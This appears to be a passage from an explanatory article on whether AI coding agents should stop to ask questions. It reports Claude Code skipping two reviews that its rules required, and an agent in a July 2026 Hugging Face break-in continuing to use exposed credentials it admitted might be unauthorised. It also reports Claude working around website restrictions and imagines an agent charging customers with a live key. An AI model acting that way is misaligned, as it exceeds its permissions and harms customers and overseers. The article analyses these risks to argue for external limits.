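| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code skipped two reviews that its written rules required. Hedwig missed none but interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed review does more harm than an extra question, which takes the developer two seconds. That may be true when the developer is at the computer, but the same question at midnight could stop the work until morning. Eleven changes and two simulated people are also too few to show how Hedwig would perform in a real team. Hedwig learns from approvals, so a busy developer who approves everything without reading it could teach it to stop asking.

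### When the agent stops asking and goes too far

Instructions against needless questions can lead an agent to guess badly, but the more serious risk is that it learns to avoid asking and takes an action that only a person could authorise. If the billing agent had no test key and had been told to gather missing information itself and not to stop, it could use the company's live key and charge real customers.

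Anthropic tries to prevent this with exceptions for destructive actions and changes of scope. The agent must also check that the evidence supports a particular restart, deletion or change of settings before going ahead. But the model has to recognise that an exception applies, and it may recognise a limit without respecting it. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns.

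Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions instead of stopping. Both companies' findings show that an agent can cause harm while trying to finish its task. Instructions against asking questions encourage it to keep going, though neither company's findings show that such instructions caused the behaviour.

A team that adds one of these instructions should count unauthorised actions and questions the agent should have asked but didn't, as well as needless questions. In the harness searches, a harness that looked much better on blocked tasks did far worse on tasks it could have completed. The test set should include some tasks where the only correct response is to ask.

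Limits outside the model are safer than exceptions in a prompt. In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps login tokens out of the environment where Claude's code runs. The service connects each environment to the code repository during setup, so the agent can save and fetch changes without handling the token. Giving the agent a token with limited powers would be simpler, but it relies on a guess about what the model could do with those powers. For the billing project, the company could keep the live key off the agent's machine. The agent could then work through the night while asking few questions, and an instruction to keep going couldn't lead it to charge a customer with that key.
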